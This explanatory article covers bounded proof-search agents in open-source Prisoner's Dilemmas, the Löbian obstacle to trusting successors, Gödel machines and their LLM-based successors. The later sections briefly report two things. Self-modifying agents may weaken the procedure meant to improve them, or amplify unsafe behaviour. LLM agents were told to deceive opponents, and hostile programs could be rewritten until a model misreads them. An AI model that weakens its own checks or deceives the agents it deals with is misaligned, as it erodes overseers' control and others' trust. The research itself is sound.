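AntiBot is contrived, but the same difficulty affects simpler matches. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly the program CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. When it plays DupocBot, that statement is false, so its search fails at every budget and it cooperates.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot does so only because its search fails, so DupocBot needs a certificate that a search with the same budget as its own fails. If such a certificate fits within k symbols, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot still cooperates.

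Such a certificate would also nearly prove that S has no short contradiction. If S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would extend it to a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. More precisely, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S can prove in about k symbols that S has no contradiction of up to about k symbols, where "about" allows an error of at most a constant multiple of (log₂ k)².

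Whether S has such a proof is an open question as far as they know, and they call it the bounded consistency problem. Friedman's lower bound is far below k, and a polynomial upper bound may be far above it. Even an upper bound proportional to k would leave the match undecided, because the proof could take k/10 symbols, which would fit in the budget, or 10k, which would not.

### The nine undecided matches

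Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of their 78 pairings for all large budgets. In the other nine, a program's action depends on whether it finds a proof that would also answer the bounded consistency problem. DupocBot plays in four of these and CIMCIC in five. Both programs cooperate if they find a proof and defect otherwise.

One of the nine involves a program called DBot, which runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove that DBot will cooperate, which means proving that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot.

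The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem, depends on two searches:

- If CIMCIC proves within its budget that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate.
- If it doesn't, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

If the open question were resolved by a proof that every proof of Con(S, n) must be much longer than n, the nine matches would be settled, because all the required certificates would be too long. A short proof of Con(S, n) might not settle them, because a program could still need more symbols to derive its opponent's action from it.

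Duclaux and colleagues assume that the certificates do not fit, and they label this as a convention. They tested how much this assumption matters by simulating populations of eight programs, with two undecided matches among them, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation under the convention, but 959 did under the opposite assumption, even though two more pairs of programs then cooperated with each other. The other 41 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

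### PrudentBot with a proof budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited computation. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates if it finds two proofs in S of at most k symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

The original PrudentBot made the second check in PA+1, because PA cannot prove that an unlimited search in PA fails. The bounded version makes both checks in S. When it plays its own copy, it has to prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot. The copy would defect because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. So PrudentBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. The two copies cooperate if such a proof exists and defect otherwise.

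Duclaux and colleagues report PrudentBot's results against fourteen opponents, and the same question affects six of them. PrudentBot's action comes first in each cell. DIMDID defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Among the rest, it cooperates with those that cooperate with CooperateBot.

| Opponent | If the certificates do not fit | If they fit |
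|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

In the last two rows, PrudentBot gets a lower payoff if the certificates fit, because it can no longer exploit its opponent. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the right-hand column it finds one, so it defects.

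A natural repair, which neither paper establishes, is to give PrudentBot a larger budget K for its second check in place of the stronger system PA+1. The copy defects against DefectBot if its first search, which still has the smaller budget k, fails. A proof of that failure certainly fits within K if K is large enough for an exhaustive check of all texts up to k symbols. PrudentBot would then seem to cooperate with its copy by the usual Löbian argument. If Pudlák's polynomial bound carries over to the way Duclaux and colleagues write proofs, K need only be polynomial in k.

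### Why self-fulfilling claims are cheaper to prove

The proof that two DupocBots cooperate grows only with log₂ k, so once the budget k is large enough, raising it further leaves more and more of it unused. In CupodTrollBot's match with DupocBot, however, a higher common budget allows DupocBot a longer certificate for the failed search, but also lengthens the search that the certificate has to cover. By Friedman's bound, the certificate must grow at least as fast as some power of k.

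Bounded programs with large enough budgets can therefore count on proving claims that a proof would make true, but not claims that depend on another program's search failing. This limits what the programs can prove, but we can often work out from outside what they do by assuming that S is sound.

### Approving a successor with a proof budget

Suppose an agent wants to approve a successor that uses the same system S but acts only on proofs of at most k symbols. As in the unlimited case, the agent must show that if the successor proves G(b), the statement that action b achieves the goal, then G(b) is true. Löb's theorem no longer rules this out.

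For example, the goal might be to keep a greenhouse above freezing for the next thousand steps. If action b would let it freeze, S can refute G(b) with a calculation of at most r symbols. A proof of G(b) within the successor's budget, combined with this refutation, would give a contradiction of about k + r symbols. So the agent can trust all the successor's proofs of this kind once it has proved Con(S, n) for some n slightly above k + r. If S is PA, the length of that proof is polynomial in k + r, and the agent could write it out using Pudlák's method instead of searching blindly. The goal needs a deadline because otherwise the first freeze could come arbitrarily late, and there would be no limit on r.

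The bound on Con(S, n) is a theorem, but using it to approve successors is an inference. The table gives the length of the agent's proof that the successor's system has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. That length depends on how the successor's system compares with the agent's.

| Successor's system | Length of the agent's proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One that the agent's system proves consistent | Proportional to log₂ n | Proved |
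| The same system, if that is PA | At least n^ε, at most polynomial in n | Proved |
| One that proves the agent's system consistent | Longer than any polynomial in n | Conjectured |

The proof in the first row is short because the agent has a general proof of consistency and only has to apply it to n. Pudlák thinks the conjecture in the last row is plausible, but proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. The conjecture does not cover every system stronger than PA. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), PA has polynomial-length proofs of limited consistency for PA plus slow consistency, a weakened consistency statement. An agent that uses PA might therefore be able to approve a bounded successor with slightly stronger axioms, which the Löbian obstacle rules out when proofs have no length limit.

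The agent's own budget also limits which successors it can approve. Suppose, for illustration, that proving Con(S, n) took n² symbols. An agent with a budget of 10²⁴ could approve a successor with a budget of about 10¹², which could approve one with about 10⁶, so trust would again run out after a few generations. If the proof took only √n symbols, budgets could grow from one generation to the next, at least for goals like the greenhouse. They could not grow much if the agent had to trust its successor on claims of every kind, because by the AntiBot argument an agent with a large budget cannot prove in full generality that a successor with twice that budget is right.

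The value of an approval also depends on how its length compares with the successor's budget. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes someone who accepts only claims about proofs of feasible length. If n were near the limit of what anyone could search, a proof that PA has no contradiction shorter than n would give her good reason to stop looking for one. But if that proof has to be far longer than n, any proof short enough to show her rules out only much shorter contradictions, so she has little reason to stop. An agent is in the same position when its successor can search for longer proofs than its approval covers. The agent also has to trust S beforehand, because an inconsistent S would prove Con(S, n) too.

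## What has been built, and what do working systems use instead?

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that approves changes to its own code by proof, ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when an agent should approve a successor. The program has two parts that run at the same time. The solver deals with the outside world by whatever method the programmer chose. The other part searches for a program to replace some or all of the machine's code, including the search code itself, together with a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

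### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that assigns a value to its whole future. The utility function can count the cost of computation, including the cost of searching for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only after it proves a *target theorem* of this form:

**Switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing the search.**

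Schmidhuber's main result is that any such rewrite is "globally optimal". If the machine continues the search, it can still switch to any program it finds later. A proof that switching now is better than continuing therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any of those programs. The comparison covers only programs that this particular search would find, so some other program might still be far better.

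The theorem assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the argument needs the system to be sound, since otherwise the machine might prove a false target theorem.

The initial search runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, rather than trying every text. It gives each technique a share of the time equal to its probability. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique with 50 instructions has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search takes about 10⁵⁰ times as long as that technique would take alone. This factor is the same for easy and hard problems, so the search is optimal under the usual classification of algorithms by how their running time grows. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such constant factors are enormous and expects the machine to reduce them by rewriting its own search, though the slow initial search has to find the first such rewrite.

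### How Löb's theorem bears on it

Suppose the machine considers rewriting itself to have a slightly faster proof searcher. The new version will also rewrite itself whenever it proves a target theorem. To show that those later rewrites will be good, the machine has to trust the new version's proofs of target theorems, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Schmidhuber answers the related worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. He says the machine makes the first rewrite only if that rewrite is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow, so one proof covers every generation. This correctly describes what the proof would have to establish, but it gives no reason to think the machine can find such a proof. The machine will probably rewrite itself seldom rather than badly. Evaluating the alternative, carrying on unchanged, is no easier, since, as Fallenstein and Soares pointed out,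 the machine can't rule out that this is already optimal.

Some target theorems avoid the difficulty. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, while a program that repeatedly presses a lever would earn the maximum. Delaying the switch to that program can only lose reward, and the program needs no further proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust any.

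Schmidhuber thinks the limits of provability should not worry us, because if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". The Löbian obstacle is a partial counterexample, since people who accept that PA is sound can trust a line of agents that use PA, even though those agents cannot approve one another.

### How far the implementation went

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was still working on an implementation at the time of MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a platform named Sleight, on which a running program can inspect and change its own code and memory at about 50 million points per second. The next task was to describe Sleight's operating rules inside a program running on it, so that the program could prove things about itself. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Another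 difficulty was that automated reasoning tools usually assume that their subject doesn't change while they work, but this program would be reasoning about its own changing state.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents", which are programs built around large language models. Like Gödel machines, these agents are meant to rewrite their own code, but they don't prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, so they are not Gödel machines in the original sense.

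### Self-trust in a theorem prover

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a narrower project that got further. It implemented a form of the self-trust principle in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. This principle lets a user who has shown that φ is provable conclude φ. Like the argument for model polymorphism, the method assumes a large cardinal, which gives a universe where everything the logic proves is true. A procedure then uses the text of φ to generate a proof that φ means the same inside that universe as outside it.

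Löb's theorem allows this kind of trust because the trusting system has a large-cardinal axiom that the trusted system lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to cover model polymorphism by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

The implementation showed that a real proof checker can carry out this kind of reasoning about its own logic, but it didn't include an agent that chooses actions or builds successors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gave toy models of such agents as the next goal. It also reported difficulties that the theory had not made obvious. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets a single theorem apply to many types of object at once. Fallenstein concluded that people who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering problems will be.

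### Cooperation by simulation

FairBot needs a proof about its opponent's code, which may be impossible to find if the code contains a large neural network. Simply running the opponent's code avoids this problem, but two programs that run each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that gets around this with a small random chance of stopping. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe its rule:

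- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what the simulated opponent does.

When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them takes the ε option and cooperates. Every program in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. Löb's theorem isn't needed, because the chain of simulations ends.

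If ε = 0.01, each run has a 1% chance of being the last, so a chain contains 1/0.01 = 100 runs on average, counting the first. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates only when it takes the ε option, so DefectBot exploits it 1% of the time. Reducing ε to 0.001 cuts this to 0.1% but raises the average chain to 1,000 runs.

With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot gets an average of 0.03 against this program, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating. An opponent that defects with probability q gets an average of 2 − (2 − 3ε)q, so defecting more often lowers its payoff whenever ε is below 2/3. Two copies of the program therefore form a program equilibrium.

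This program sometimes cooperates with a defector, which FairBot never does if its proof system is sound. It also acts on a single sample of an opponent's behaviour, which may be misleading if the opponent acts at random. If the opponent's code runs forever, so does the simulation. But the program is at least as robust as FairBot to changes in how an opponent is written, because it treats opponents that behave alike the same way.

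### Where simulation fails

The obvious extension to three players is to simulate both opponents. With ε = 0.01, each run then starts 1.98 new runs on average. Cooper and colleagues show that the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails in games where a player has to punish one particular defector, because a simulated player that defects may be punishing a defection it saw in its own simulation. The player running the simulation then can't tell who defected first.

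Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and uses the count as its depth. It then runs all the programs with numbers removed from the front of the list, which puts them at smaller depths. The process ends because every program stops at depth zero. The number of runs still multiplies at each level, which makes the average running time infinite for small ε. But most of these runs are duplicates, and storing their results reduces the average time to a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the players' strategies are quick to compute.

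With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, the programs cannot sustain some cooperative outcomes. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single pirate cannot enforce a fair split against a defector.

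Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4. The other two each simulate her using their own random numbers, so each sees a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of what the other sees and of what she actually does. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, and the first pirate keeps her 14. Punishing her by defecting doesn't work, because she still gets 14 when others defect too. She earns at least 10.65 on average, more than she would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions about halting, the same problem affects every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it. Programs that compare source code can sustain full cooperation here, but they are as fragile as CliqueBot.

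### Replacing proof with testing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's aim of a self-improving system but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is an improvement. They argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for systems built around language models. For example, an extra tool might improve a system's performance or worsen it, depending on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

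Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent examine its own test results, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks. It starts with 10 tasks, and agents that do well get more, up to 200 in one of the two experiments.
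4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The changes included more precise editing tools and a step that makes several attempts at a task and chooses the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

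Progress was slower without self-modification, when the original agent made all the changes, and without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest version. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so requiring every change to bring an immediate improvement would have ended its lineage early.

A score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the system must sometimes have ranked agents wrongly. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that agent is. But the gain of 30 points is too large to be noise, and it carried over to tests not used for selection. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

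Self-modification was also limited. The language model stayed fixed, and the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself.

Testing doesn't provide a guarantee that holds across generations. By the usual statistical bound, an agent that passed all of 200 tests could still fail on up to 1.5% of similar tasks, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Each rewrite changes the code, so the new version needs its own tests. Tests also cover only what their designers thought to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, repeated self-modification could amplify undesirable behaviour over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated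 environments with time limits.

### Successors in 2026

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which concerns the long-run effect of a rewrite, but it is estimated from the descendants produced so far. Another later system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task instead of in a separate phase beforehand.

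Other systems remove the fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, both Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. This moves them closer to the original idea of a machine that can change any part of itself. It also makes good changes harder to guarantee, since an agent might weaken the procedure that is supposed to produce them. None of these systems requires the kind of proof Schmidhuber had in mind.

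### Language models that read each other's programs

A language model can read an opponent's code and guess what it will do, without proving anything or running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also tested versions with the comments removed and every name replaced by a meaningless string.

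| Model | Correct on original code | Correct with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The figures for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen are for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but 88% accuracy is low for deciding whom to trust. If two cooperative programs each relied on a reader with that accuracy, and their errors were independent, both would recognise each other as cooperative only about 77% of the time.

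Using a language model instead of proof search gives up some robustness to rewritten opponents as well as certainty. When FairBot fails to find an existing proof, it misses a chance to cooperate, but no one exploits it. A language model can also mistake a defector for a cooperator. Scrambled names had little effect on the best models, but those names were not chosen to deceive. Someone with access to the model could keep rewriting a hostile program until the model misread it, whereas no rewriting can produce a valid proof of a false statement in a sound system.

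Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's code as they played. The researchers gave agents one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deception or exploitation, or maximise it using deception where that helps. They ran each pairing ten times, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on a game about collecting coins on a grid.

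Agents of all three kinds generally did best against those told to avoid deception. The agents told to avoid deception lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Much of this cooperation therefore came from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation even when players can't see each other's code. The results are weaker evidence about cooperation in a single game, where FairBot's method matters most.

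The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the coin game, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. It improves the programs through written feedback instead of relying only on the model's initial reasoning, and extends the approach to Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which players may have to work together to collect food.

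These approaches could still use proof. A language model's reasoning may be too complicated to prove anything about, but the program it submits is ordinary code, which a proof checker could in principle examine. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try this, and they leave open whether such programs can meet safety requirements that a machine can verify.
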